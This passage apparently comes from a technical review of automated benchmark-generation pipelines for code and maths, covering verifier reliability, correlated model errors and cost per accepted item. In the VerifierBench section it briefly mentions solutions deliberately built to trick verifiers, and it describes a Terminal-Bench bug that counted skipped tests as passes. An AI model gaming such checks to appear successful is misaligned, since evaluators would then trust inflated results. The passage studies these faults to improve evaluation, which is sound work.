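The third position allows 1 and 6 but nothing in between, so the old method of overlapping ranges no longer works. With up to 100,000 positions and limits up to a billion, a solver can't try every *x* either. A fast solution works through the binary digits, dividing each range into blocks of numbers that share their leading digits, because XOR moves such a block as a whole. According to *BenchEvolver*'s project page, the target models solved the seed in all eight attempts and the XOR version in four.

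A small change to the wording greatly changes the solution, which is the method's aim. The change may also have introduced a fault. The seed requires at least two numbers, but the published summary of the new problem allows an empty list, which has no first number. The count is undefined in that case unless the full statement adds a rule for it.

Other seeds went through several rounds. One began as the task of finding the largest value that appears exactly once in a list. The next version applied the same task to many stretches of the list, and the one after that to paths through a tree. The system also works on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, where it turned a pendulum simulation into the reverse problem of estimating unknown starting conditions and parameters from a few observations.

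### How much does the order matter?

*BenchEvolver* compares its full system with one version that writes the question first and another that has no memory. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the problems in all three, starting from the same 65 LiveCodeBench seeds. The table shows how many seeds led to at least one accepted problem. The last column gives the share of accepted problems that Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, later judged valid.

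| Version | Easy seeds | Medium seeds | Hard seeds | All seeds | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 12 of 22 | 11 of 23 | 6 of 20 | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |
| Without memory | 13 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 9 of 20 | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Full system | 17 of 22 | 16 of 23 | 12 of 20 | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |

Starting with the solution clearly helped. The gap between 29 and 45 seeds is unlikely to be due to chance, and the share of invalid problems fell from about one in five to one in forty. The gap between 37 and 45 seeds could be due to chance, but the memory seems to have improved validity. Without it, about one in seven accepted problems was invalid, even though the program was still written first. Perhaps the record of earlier rejections helps the model avoid repeating its mistakes.

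The 97.7% is the best result from the tests. The full system reached 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.9% with Gemini-3-Flash. A model also made these judgements, and it may have missed some of the same faults as the earlier checks.

Human reviewers found that the changes were more than superficial. Six expert competitive programmers rated 207 generated problems, grouped with their seeds, without knowing which was which. The median estimated difficulty, on the scale used by the programming-contest site Codeforces, was 1125 for the seeds and 2100 for the generated problems. Clarity also rose slightly, from 4.45 to 4.83 out of 5. In 95.6% of the groups, at least one generated problem needed a type of algorithm that the seed didn't.

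*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu et al., 2026) also wrote solutions before problems, on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-V3 turned pieces of code from GitHub into self-contained solutions with test inputs. The pipeline ran the solutions in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, to get the outputs, and the model then wrote a problem to match the code and the tests. The benchmark has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. For 14 of the languages, the team translated problems from more common languages. The pipeline dropped problems that a weaker model solved in all ten attempts, which removed 25.1% of those in Python. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, solved 55.4% of the final set.

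Annotators checked problems in six of the languages and found 87.6% correct. The most common fault was a question that left out something needed to pass the tests, such as the name of a function or a case in which the program must produce a particular message. Running the reference program can't reveal the omission, since that program already has the right function name and produces the right message. DeepSeek-R1 had already compared every question with its tests, and the annotators worked from the model's analysis, so the true error rate may be higher.

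### LiveCodeBench-Plus

The most practical product of *BenchEvolver* is LiveCodeBench-Plus, a benchmark for strong coding models. *BenchEvolver* started with 52 medium and 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The target models already solved 31 of the medium and 57 of the hard problems reliably enough for those problems to serve as seeds. Of these seeds, 23 medium and 43 hard ones led to a total of 90 accepted problems.

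Human reviewers then checked the problems for correctness and scored their quality. The team kept the 64 problems that scored at least 3 out of 5 and that eight models together solved between 5% and 75% of the time. Some of the 26 rejected problems may have been correct but too easy or too dull. Adding 27 difficult originals brought the total to 91.

The table compares the hard seeds with the 55 problems derived from them, before the final selection.

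| Model | Hard seeds | Derived problems | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
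| Average | 87.0% | 45.7% | 46.3% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the hard problems, and its own score fell by almost 40 points on them. Like GPT-4o with CHASE-QA, it couldn't reliably solve the problems it had written.

Some of the fall comes from selection, because the system chose seeds that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro could solve and then kept new problems that the same two models failed more often. But the scores of the other six models, which were not used in the selection, fell by about 41 points on average, compared with 42 for the two target models. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to carry over to other models.

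Time limits may explain part of the remaining fall. Every request had a ten-minute limit, and harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so a slow model could run out of time on a problem it could otherwise solve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ran in a high-effort thinking mode, dropped by 60 points.

LiveCodeBench-Plus separates strong models from weaker ones. But with only 91 problems, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro is weak evidence of which is better. All eight models tested predate GPT-6, and the current leading models may score considerably higher.

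Such problems can also be useful for training. In another experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, made harder versions of problems it had solved in all five attempts. It produced 586 accepted problems from 404 seeds. The team then trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed all the tests. The table gives the best average score reached during training.

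| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | New medium problems by Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 original problems | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 generated problems | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both sets | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The generated problems helped on all three tests, including one whose problems came from a different model. The gain was modest on the two public benchmarks, where using both the generated and original problems beat using the originals alone by 3.6 and 2.1 points, or about three problems out of 80 and two out of 96. Such small differences are less reliable because the team ran each version only twice and used test scores to pick the best point in training.

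### One program for many questions

In *VeRA*, a program also determines the answer, but one program can serve any number of questions. A model, here GPT-5, turns a seed into a specification with three main parts. The template is a question with blanks. The generator program chooses values for the blanks. The verifier program checks that the values are allowed and calculates the answer. For chosen values θ, the template gives the question T(θ), and the verifier program gives V(θ) = (valid, *y*), where *y* is the answer key. Once the specification exists, an ordinary computer can produce new items in milliseconds without calling a model.

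In the equivalent mode, the new questions need the same reasoning as the seed but have different names, numbers or wording, and sometimes a different language. The pipeline tests the verifier program by running it on the seed's numbers and checking that it returns the seed's known answer. This catches many mistakes, but a wrong program can still pass a single test. If Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 away, the correct formula *n* − *k* gives 3, but so does the wrong formula *k* + 1. GPT-5 is unlikely to make that mistake, but in a competition problem it might miss a case that arises only with larger numbers.

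In the hardened mode, the model changes the task itself, for example by having Alice buy more apples afterwards. The seed's answer no longer applies, so a judge model, again GPT-5, has to distinguish the program's answer from slightly altered ones.

One published example shows how a change of this kind can spoil a question. The seed is a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Triangle ABC has circumcentre O (the centre of the circle through its corners) and incentre I (the centre of the circle that touches its sides). The circles have radii 13 and 6, and IA is perpendicular to OI. The product AB × AC is then 468, six times the product of the radii.

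The hardened version sets the angle between the lines to 60° and the radii to 15 and 5, and its answer key is 600. But two lines that meet at 60° also form an angle of 120°. The product is 600 if angle AIO is 60° and 375 if it is 120°, and a suitable triangle exists in both cases. The seed avoided this ambiguity because perpendicular lines form only right angles. Unless the full wording specifies which angle is meant, the hardened question has two defensible answers, and the verifier program returns only one of them.

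### Spreading the cost

A specification costs money once, after which new items are almost free. Cheng and colleagues express the cost of an item as

cost per item = *C*ₛᵧₙₜₕ / *N* + *C*ₛₐₘₚₗₑ,

where *C*ₛᵧₙₜₕ is the cost of creating the specification, *N* is the number of items drawn from it, and *C*ₛₐₘₚₗₑ is the tiny cost of drawing one. They spent about $100 on specifications for 1,319 GSM8K seeds, or 8 cents per seed, and about $3,000 on 270 AIME seeds, or $11 per seed. Five items from an AIME seed would therefore cost about $2.20 each, and a thousand would cost about a cent each.

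A thousand items from one specification are worth less than a thousand separate problems, because they only show how reliably a model handles one problem with different numbers. The formula also matters less in the hardened mode, where the judge has to examine each problem and the pipeline takes at most two from any one attempt at a specification to keep them varied. A full set of five therefore needs at least three successful attempts.

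The great advantage of cheap items is that an evaluator can renew a benchmark with new questions after a model has finished training, so the model can't have memorised their answers. But it may still have learnt the method. In the triangle example, a model that remembers "six times the product of the radii" will correctly answer every equivalent version. Cheng and colleagues have published their code and data, but for this reason they recommend keeping the specifications for future evaluations private.

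### Do new numbers expose memorised answers?

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on equivalent versions of two years of AIME problems, with 30 seeds and 60 new items for each year. The average score fell from 84.5% to 70.2% on the 2024 problems, and from 79.2% to 72.1% on the 2025 problems, which had been public for less time. Fourteen of the 16 models fell further on the 2024 problems. GPT-5.1 at high effort dropped from 92.0% to 75.3% on the 2024 problems but only from 88.7% to 88.3% on the 2025 problems.

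This suggests that familiarity had raised the scores on the older problems. For example, one seed problem is to count the ways to place white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid under certain rules, and DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 902. The new version has a grid of only two cells, and the chips must be either both red or both purple, so the answer is 2. The model answered 5, which would be correct for a 2 × 2 grid with the same supply of chips. It seems to have treated the grid as square, like the original.

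But changing the numbers can also make a problem harder. Another seed is about colouring the corners of an octagon, and its new version uses a 12-sided figure, which has many more cases to count. Gemini-3-Pro solved the original and failed on the new version, but it might have done so even if it had never seen the original. Comparing the two years helps only if the new numbers made both sets harder by about the same amount, which is uncertain with 30 seeds in each. The evidence for some memorisation is good, but the 14-point fall does not measure how much there was.

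New numbers don't lower scores on every benchmark. On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the average score barely changed, from 58.3% to 57.3%. The pipeline failed to produce a specification for 11 of the problems and only reworded them, but it made new versions of the other 89.

### When hardened problems are easier

The hardened mode works much less well on hard seeds. The table gives the average scores of the same 16 models. The last column uses the variant of each seed that the judge picked as hardest.

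| Source of seeds | Number of seeds | Seeds | Hardened variants | Chosen as hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 265 | 89.8% | 73.6% | not reported |
| AIME 2024, second paper | 14 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| AMO-Bench | 50 | 31.8% | 43.0% | 38.4% |

Scores fell on both the 2024 AIME problems and the larger AIME set. The average drop on the 2024 problems is somewhat exaggerated by Kimi-K2-thinking, which fell from 85.7% to 15.1% yet scored 45.7% on the supposedly hardest variants, so something may have gone wrong with that run. Without this model, the average drop is 13.5 points instead of 17.1, which is still substantial.

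On Beyond-AIME, hardening made no difference on average. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems, it made the problems easier for 15 of the 16 models. Even the variants chosen as hardest were easier than the originals. Cheng and colleagues present scores of around 50% as evidence that the method can create difficult problems, but the original problems in these two sets were already difficult.

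The judge is a likely cause. On Beyond-AIME, it rejected 44.0% of the candidates that had passed the verifier program. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 rejections by hand and concluded that some of the problems were valid but too hard for the judge. The pipeline kept trying until every seed had five variants. If the judge more often rejects the hardest problems, repeated attempts replace them with easier ones that it can confirm. This would also help explain why GPT-5 at high effort, a version of the model that wrote and judged the problems, improved from 40.0% to 58.4% on AMO-Bench.

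The other likely cause is that a very hard problem often depends on a particular combination of conditions, so changing one of them can make it easier. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, found a similar limit in programming. Their system starts with a random Codeforces problem rated below 2200. A model changes its conditions and writes the new question together with a fast solution and a brute-force one. The new problems were on average about 334 rating points harder than the seeds, but those made from very difficult seeds were only slightly harder, because the model had few useful changes left to make.

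*AutoCode* accepts a problem only if the fast and brute-force solutions agree on every test that the brute-force one can finish. This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. Human experts considered 61.6% of the problems good enough for training models, but only 3.2% good enough for top contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. In about 4.2% of cases, the model had written a solvable problem that it couldn't solve itself. Zhou and colleagues also found the model o3 almost useless for judging quality, because its ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' ratings.

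The results for AMO-Bench show why a pipeline should measure difficulty instead of assuming that an instruction to make a problem harder has worked. *BenchEvolver* measures it, but its main experiments start with problems that the target models already solve, so they don't show that the method can make a frontier problem harder. For seeds that models still fail, the equivalent mode of *VeRA* looks more useful. On Beyond-AIME, it produced new questions of almost the same difficulty, while the hardened mode's questions were no harder on average and had less reliable answers.

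## How reliable are the verifiers, and what does checking repeatedly buy?

Every kind of verifier misses some faults because of the way it works. For example, a program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover, or the tests' expected outputs may be wrong. The table lists the main kinds of verifier in benchmark pipelines.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can get through |
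|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | The program gives the expected outputs on the inputs tried, within the time limit | A program that is wrong or too slow on other inputs; tests that contradict the question |
| Formal solver | Two formal descriptions don't conflict in any case up to a set size | A mistake in both descriptions; a rule missing from both |
| Agreement among models | Several models reach the same answer | A mistake that models tend to share |
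| Model judging an answer | The judge finds the answer correct | A plausible wrong answer; an ambiguity the judge doesn't notice |
| Person | A reviewer found no fault | A fault that takes longer to find than the reviewer spends looking |

Code execution and formal solvers are exact, in that a wrong output can't pass by looking convincing. But they depend on tests or formal descriptions, which in a generated benchmark are usually written by a model.

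### Tests that pass wrong programs

Problems written by people can also have weak tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection of programming problems, are wrong. In CodeContests, another collection, 46% of the programs that pass are correct but too slow.

A slow program can easily pass if the tests don't include the inputs that make it slow. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree (a branching network) to its root. A simple program follows each path separately. Random trees have short paths, so the program finishes quickly on random tests. On a single chain of 100,000 nodes, however, it needs about five billion steps, while a program that uses each node's distance to compute the next needs about 100,000.

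He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce such tests for 26,600 contest problems. GPT-4o writes a few small inputs directly and writes programs to generate larger ones. Some of these programs choose random values within the problem's limits. For others, GPT-4o first describes flawed solutions, then targets their weaknesses. Another program discards illegal inputs. The expected outputs come from up to eight solutions written by people, two of which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The API charges were 23 cents per problem.

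To measure the quality of the new tests, called HardTests, He and colleagues ran them on programs that the contest sites' official tests had already judged. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that pass. The table compares HardTests with two earlier collections of tests. The hardest problems are those at level 4 or above on a seven-level scale.

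| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs: precision | Precision on hardest problems | GPT-4o programs: precision | Precision on hardest problems | GPT-4o programs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 84.7% | 57.7% | 89.0% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 80.9% | 47.3% | 97.7% |
| HardTests, complete | 79.2% | 55.9% | 93.2% | 82.4% | 96.5% |

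The inputs GPT-4o wrote directly were the weakest tests. On the hardest problems, 92% of the small Qwen model's programs that passed these tests were wrong. Adding the generated inputs greatly raised precision and lowered recall very little.

Precision also depends on who wrote the programs. Nearly all of a weak model's attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so even a strict test suite may pass more wrong programs than right ones. On programs written by people, TACO's tests had slightly higher precision than HardTests (81.5% against 79.1%), but they rejected 19% of correct programs, while HardTests rejected 7%.

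*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) also suggests that models found slow programs especially hard to expose. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% against programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9% against programs that took too long. Human experts did much better overall.

A generated benchmark can copy most of this method but lacks the human solutions, because a newly invented problem usually has only the pipeline's own reference program. If that program is wrong, better inputs add more wrong outputs to the answer key.

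### Verifiers that models write

Some tasks have many valid solutions, so a list of expected outputs is not enough to verify them. For example, an agent asked to cancel a booking may look up the customer first or the booking first. The verifier has to accept either order and still reject an agent that cancels the wrong booking.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write such verifiers. An agent receives the same instructions and environment as a solver, and writes a program that marks any attempted solution as a pass or a fail. The 222 tasks involve calling functions, changing the state of a simulated service or repairing software. The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases in total, of which 1,566 are valid solutions, including unusual ones, and 3,427 are invalid, including deliberate attempts to trick the verifier.

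All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

In the detailed records of nine models, 88–96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In a separate set of runs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers did this. If a pipeline used such a verifier as an answer key, the item would be impossible to solve but would look extremely hard.

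The agents could test their verifiers on sample solutions of their own, but these often rested on the same assumptions as the verifiers. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. Its sample solution didn't use the query either, so it couldn't have exposed the omission. The sample never passed, because the agent had used up its allowed runs. The finished verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

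Another task was to repair Django, a framework for building websites. The agent tested its verifier on a repair in one file and fixed problems until the valid samples passed and the invalid ones failed. But the verifier also rejected legitimate changes to certain other files. The tests didn't reveal this because none of the agent's samples changed those files.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers in this way. For eight, the agent had tested only solutions that the mistaken rule allowed, and for the other eight, no valid sample had passed. The cases were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

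More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because one misunderstanding of the task had shaped both the rule and the examples. Invalid samples don't help much either, because a bad repair can break both a real requirement and the invented one, and the verifier then appears to be working when it rejects the repair. More reasoning effort changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by only about a point in either direction. Yin and colleagues suggest changing a passing solution in one way that the task permits, such as making the repair in a different file, and checking that it still passes. They haven't tested how much this helps.

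Verifiers in established benchmarks also have faults. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from such benchmarks and dropped 45 because of defects in the existing verifiers or answer keys. They dropped all 37 of their tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 35 of them because of a single error that made the software reading the test results count skipped tests as passes.

### Comparing two descriptions with a formal solver

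A formal solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It can search a huge number of cases without running each one. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used a solver called Z3 to check items for agents that must follow a manual.

In one example, a company's manual covers equipment purchases. An employee asks for a monitor, and the agent must check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to fetch one. The answer key is a list of rules that specify which tool calls the agent must make, which it must not make, and their order.

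GPT-5.4 writes this list and, separately, a formal model of the relevant part of the manual. The model states when each tool may be used and what changes afterwards. Z3 then searches sequences of up to 16 calls for disagreements between the list and the model. A forward search looks for a sequence that satisfies the answer key but breaks the manual's conditions. Finding one suggests that the key is too lenient. A backward search looks for a sequence that fits the model of the manual but violates one rule in the key, which would suggest that the rule is too strict.

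In an early version of the monitor item, the key required both calls but did not specify their order. Z3 found a sequence in which the agent assigned the worker before checking the inventory. The system then added the missing rule and ran the search again.

The pipeline allowed up to five rounds of repair. Of its 703 candidates, 373 passed the forward search and 297 the backward one. The researchers inspected every validated item, edited some and removed others, which left 285, or 41% of the candidates. This yield ranged from 26% for a long manual on cabin safety to 71% for a short one on airline bookings. The two searches don't seem to be strictly successive stages, because the airline-booking count rises from 49 in the forward search to 57 in the backward one.

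Anand and colleagues discarded candidates that still had conflicts after five rounds, although people could probably have saved some of them using the system's interface for resolving conflicts. The pass rate also depended on the generator. In one run, Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, got only 11 of 48 candidates through within 13 rounds, while GPT-5.4 got about half of its candidates through in five.

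The main risk is that GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake in both descriptions, so Z3 finds no conflict. Anand and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.4 inventing the same false rule twice, but they did find mistakes that came from a shared source. One item, based on a guide to playing a doctor in a video game, required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies. Another part of the guide lists other suitable foods, such as corn and yogurt, but GPT-5.4 hadn't received that part for either description, so both omitted these foods.

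Other faults involved details that the solver couldn't judge. Some keys required an exact delivery address, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" would fail. Some airline items required city names where the booking tool expected airport codes.

At least one published item still seems to have a wrong answer key. A patient has a faint glow, which the manual lists as a sign of radiation poisoning. The prescribed treatment is anti-radiation medication, but the key requires the agent to give "bed_rest" as the medicine. Both the solver and the human inspection apparently missed this.

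### What several checks can achieve

If one check lets too many bad items through, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose a share *w* of the candidates is invalid. Each verifier passes an invalid candidate with probability *a* (false acceptance) and rejects a valid one with probability *r* (false rejection). A valid candidate passes one check with probability 1 − *r*. If the checks are independent and a candidate must pass all *k* of them, a valid candidate survives with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ and an invalid one with probability *a*ᵏ. Therefore

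accepted share = (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ + *w* *a*ᵏ,

invalid share of accepted items = *w* *a*ᵏ / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ + *w* *a*ᵏ].

If 30% of candidates are invalid (*w* = 0.30), a pool of 1,000 contains 700 valid items and 300 invalid ones. A check that accepts 20% of invalid items (*a* = 0.2) and rejects 10% of valid ones (*r* = 0.1) passes 630 valid items and 60 invalid ones. It accepts 69% of the candidates, and 8.7% of the accepted items are invalid. If items must pass three independent checks, about 510 valid items and two or three invalid ones remain. The pipeline then accepts 51% of the candidates, and about 0.5% of the accepted items are invalid.

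Requiring a candidate to pass all three checks rejects 120 more valid items than a single check does. If a candidate needs only two passes out of three, the pipeline accepts 71% of candidates, but 4.4% of the accepted items are invalid.

All of this assumes the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If their mistakes are fully correlated, every candidate that passes the first check also passes the second and third. Three checks then accept the same 69% of candidates, with the same 8.7% invalid, at three times the cost. For example, a fixed program run three times on the same input gives the same result each time.

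Real verifiers usually fall in between. Suppose one invalid candidate in ten has a fault that every verifier misses, and each verifier independently has a one-in-nine chance of passing each of the others. A single verifier still passes 20% of invalid candidates. The table shows the results if false rejections remain independent.

| Checks that must all pass | Accepted, independent errors | Invalid among accepted | Accepted, some shared faults | Invalid among accepted |
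|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 8.7% | 69.0% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 2.1% | 60.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 0.02% | 44.3% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 24.4% | almost 0 | 27.4% | 10.9% |

When the verifiers share faults, a second check lowers the share of invalid items in the set, but a third doesn't lower it further. More checks raise it, because they keep discarding valid items while the 30 invalid ones that fool every verifier remain. After ten checks, the share of invalid items is higher than after one.

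### How strict should a judge be?

Cheng and colleagues require the judge of their hardened problems to get at least four of five trials right. In each trial, the judge sees a problem with a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Two trials use the answer from the verifier program, and three use slightly altered answers, such as the original plus or minus 1. A judge that accepts every answer gets two trials right, and one that rejects every answer gets three, so both fail.

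Doctoral students in scientific and technical fields checked 50 randomly chosen variants of AIME problems for comparison.

| Correct verdicts required | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 14 |

Requiring a perfect score would have removed one bad item and 11 more good ones. Cheng and colleagues chose four, which seems reasonable when each item is expensive to produce. (They give the 14 false rejections as 22%, but 14 of 50 is 28%.)

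Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 items were invalid, so the counts aren't enough to calculate the false acceptance rate *a*, which is the share of invalid items that the judge passed. If five were invalid, the judge passed one of the five, which is no better than the verifier in the example above. The false rejection rate is probably higher on problems harder than AIME.

All five trials can also miss a second defensible answer if it is far from the key. The altered answers are close to the key, so they mainly test whether the judge can tell it from nearby values. In the hardened triangle problem with a 60° angle, both 600 and 375 were defensible, but comparing 600 with 599 and 601 gives a judge no particular reason to consider 375.

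### Why models make the same mistakes

Using a different model for each check makes errors more independent, but less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

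Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as you would expect if shared training produces shared mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This may be because developers train on much the same text and strong models learn more of it, including its misconceptions. Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the agreement, since two accurate models that both give the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

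Some questions also have a particularly tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. The measure is

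*n*ₑff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*],

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. If *φ* is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if it is 1, they count as one.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

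The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes in other standard ways, closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

The most useful result for pipelines that require every verifier to agree is that the nine judges' unanimous answers were right on 290 of 319 pairs, or 90.9%. If the judges' errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%.

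These sentence pairs are often open to interpretation, so some of the 29 unanimous errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. Judges would probably make fewer unanimous errors in arithmetic. But an ambiguous exam question poses much the same problem, since several models may answer based on one reading and miss the other.

Choosing judges from different families helps somewhat, but giving the same model a new prompt adds little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on labels for online products, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families as about 1.8. The full panel of 21 was equivalent to only about 2.6 votes, though it outperformed every individual judge.

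A pipeline can gain more by changing what the verifier does or what information it gets than by repeating the same check. For example, the brute-force program in *BenchEvolver* is unlikely to repeat a slip in the fast reference program because it uses a different algorithm, though it may still repeat a misreading that the problem's wording makes likely. CHASE's two arithmetic verifiers, by contrast, did the same task with the same information.

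## How many candidates survive, and what does an accepted item cost?

A pipeline can lose candidates at every stage, so it has several yields. A stage yield is the share of candidates entering a stage that come out of it, and the overall yield is the product of the stage yields:

*Y* = *y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *yₖ*

In the hypothetical pipeline for arithmetic problems, the verifier passed 60% of candidates and the failure screen kept 25% of those, so the overall yield was 15%.

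The unit used to measure yield matters as much as the stage. Suppose pipeline A makes five attempts at each of 100 seeds and ends with 50 items, while pipeline B makes one attempt at each of 100 seeds and ends with 20. Pipeline A has the higher yield per seed (50% against 20%) but the lower yield per attempt (10% against 20%). Among real pipelines, CHASE-MATH kept 22 items for every 100 seeds but only about one for every 200 attempts. *BenchEvolver* got 90 accepted problems from 88 seeds, a per-seed yield of 102%.

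Cost per accepted item is easier to compare:

cost per accepted item = average cost per candidate / *Y*

If each attempt costs $1, pipeline A costs $5 per seed with a 50% yield, or $1 per attempt with a 10% yield. Either way, an accepted item costs $10, compared with $5 for pipeline B. Cost and yield can be measured per seed or per attempt, as long as both use the same unit.

The average cost per candidate depends on the order of the stages. If stage *i* costs *cᵢ* for each candidate that reaches it, then

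average cost per candidate = *c*₁ + *y*₁*c*₂ + *y*₁*y*₂*c*₃ + …

A builder therefore saves money by putting cheap checks that reject many candidates before expensive ones.

### Losing nine candidates in ten

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work through the formula. The benchmark tests whether a model notices that a financial question is ambiguous and asks the user to clarify. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could refer to the whole company, which made $46.75 billion in 2023, or to its Family of Apps segment, which made $62.87 billion. Each item has an intended answer, another answer that a model might give by default, and a hidden context that determines which one the user wants.

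GPT-5 reads a passage from a company's filings and writes an item, or rejects the passage if it contains no suitable ambiguity. Fourteen coded rules then remove faulty items, such as those whose context gives away the answer. Finally, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each try the question five times without the context. If at least two of the ten attempts reach the intended answer through the intended reading, the pipeline rejects the item as too easy to guess.

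Of 1,127 passages, 11.5% led to a viable item, and 98.5% of those items survived the ten attempts. The overall yield was 0.115 × 0.985, or 11.3%, and almost all the losses occurred during construction.

A rejected passage cost $0.020, and a viable one cost $0.155, including its ten attempts. The average passage cost 0.885 × $0.020 + 0.115 × $0.155, or about $0.0355. At 0.113 accepted items per passage, an accepted item cost $0.0355 / 0.113, or about $0.31.

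Rejected passages account for about half of the $0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that these passages dominate the cost, but the ten attempts also add about 14 cents to each accepted item, if GPT-5's first call costs about 2 cents whether or not it finds an ambiguity. In this run, the attempts removed only about two of 130 viable items. Fewer attempts might have been enough, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

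Yield also varied widely by source. The pool had 780 passages from DocFinQA, an older set of questions about long US filings, but the released benchmark has only 3 items from that source. It has 50 items from the source that supplied 111 passages made from machine-readable data in US filings, and 120 from the Chinese annual reports, which supplied 237 passages. Dividing these numbers doesn't give exact yields, because 11.3% of 1,127 is only about 127, so some of the benchmark's 173 items must come from other runs. Even so, DocFinQA yielded far less than the other two sources. The team had built the Chinese passages around pairs of figures that readers confuse, such as profit with and without one-off gains, so those passages already contained a usable ambiguity.

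Choosing better passages would save more money than making the checks cheaper. If half the passages were viable and the other figures stayed the same, an accepted item would cost about 18 cents instead of 31. Wang and colleagues also recommend choosing passages more carefully. They estimate that 1,000 items would cost about $309, but at the present yield that would take nearly 9,000 passages. Some kinds of ambiguity are so rare that spending more would hardly help. The pipeline produced no items about original and amended versions of a filing.

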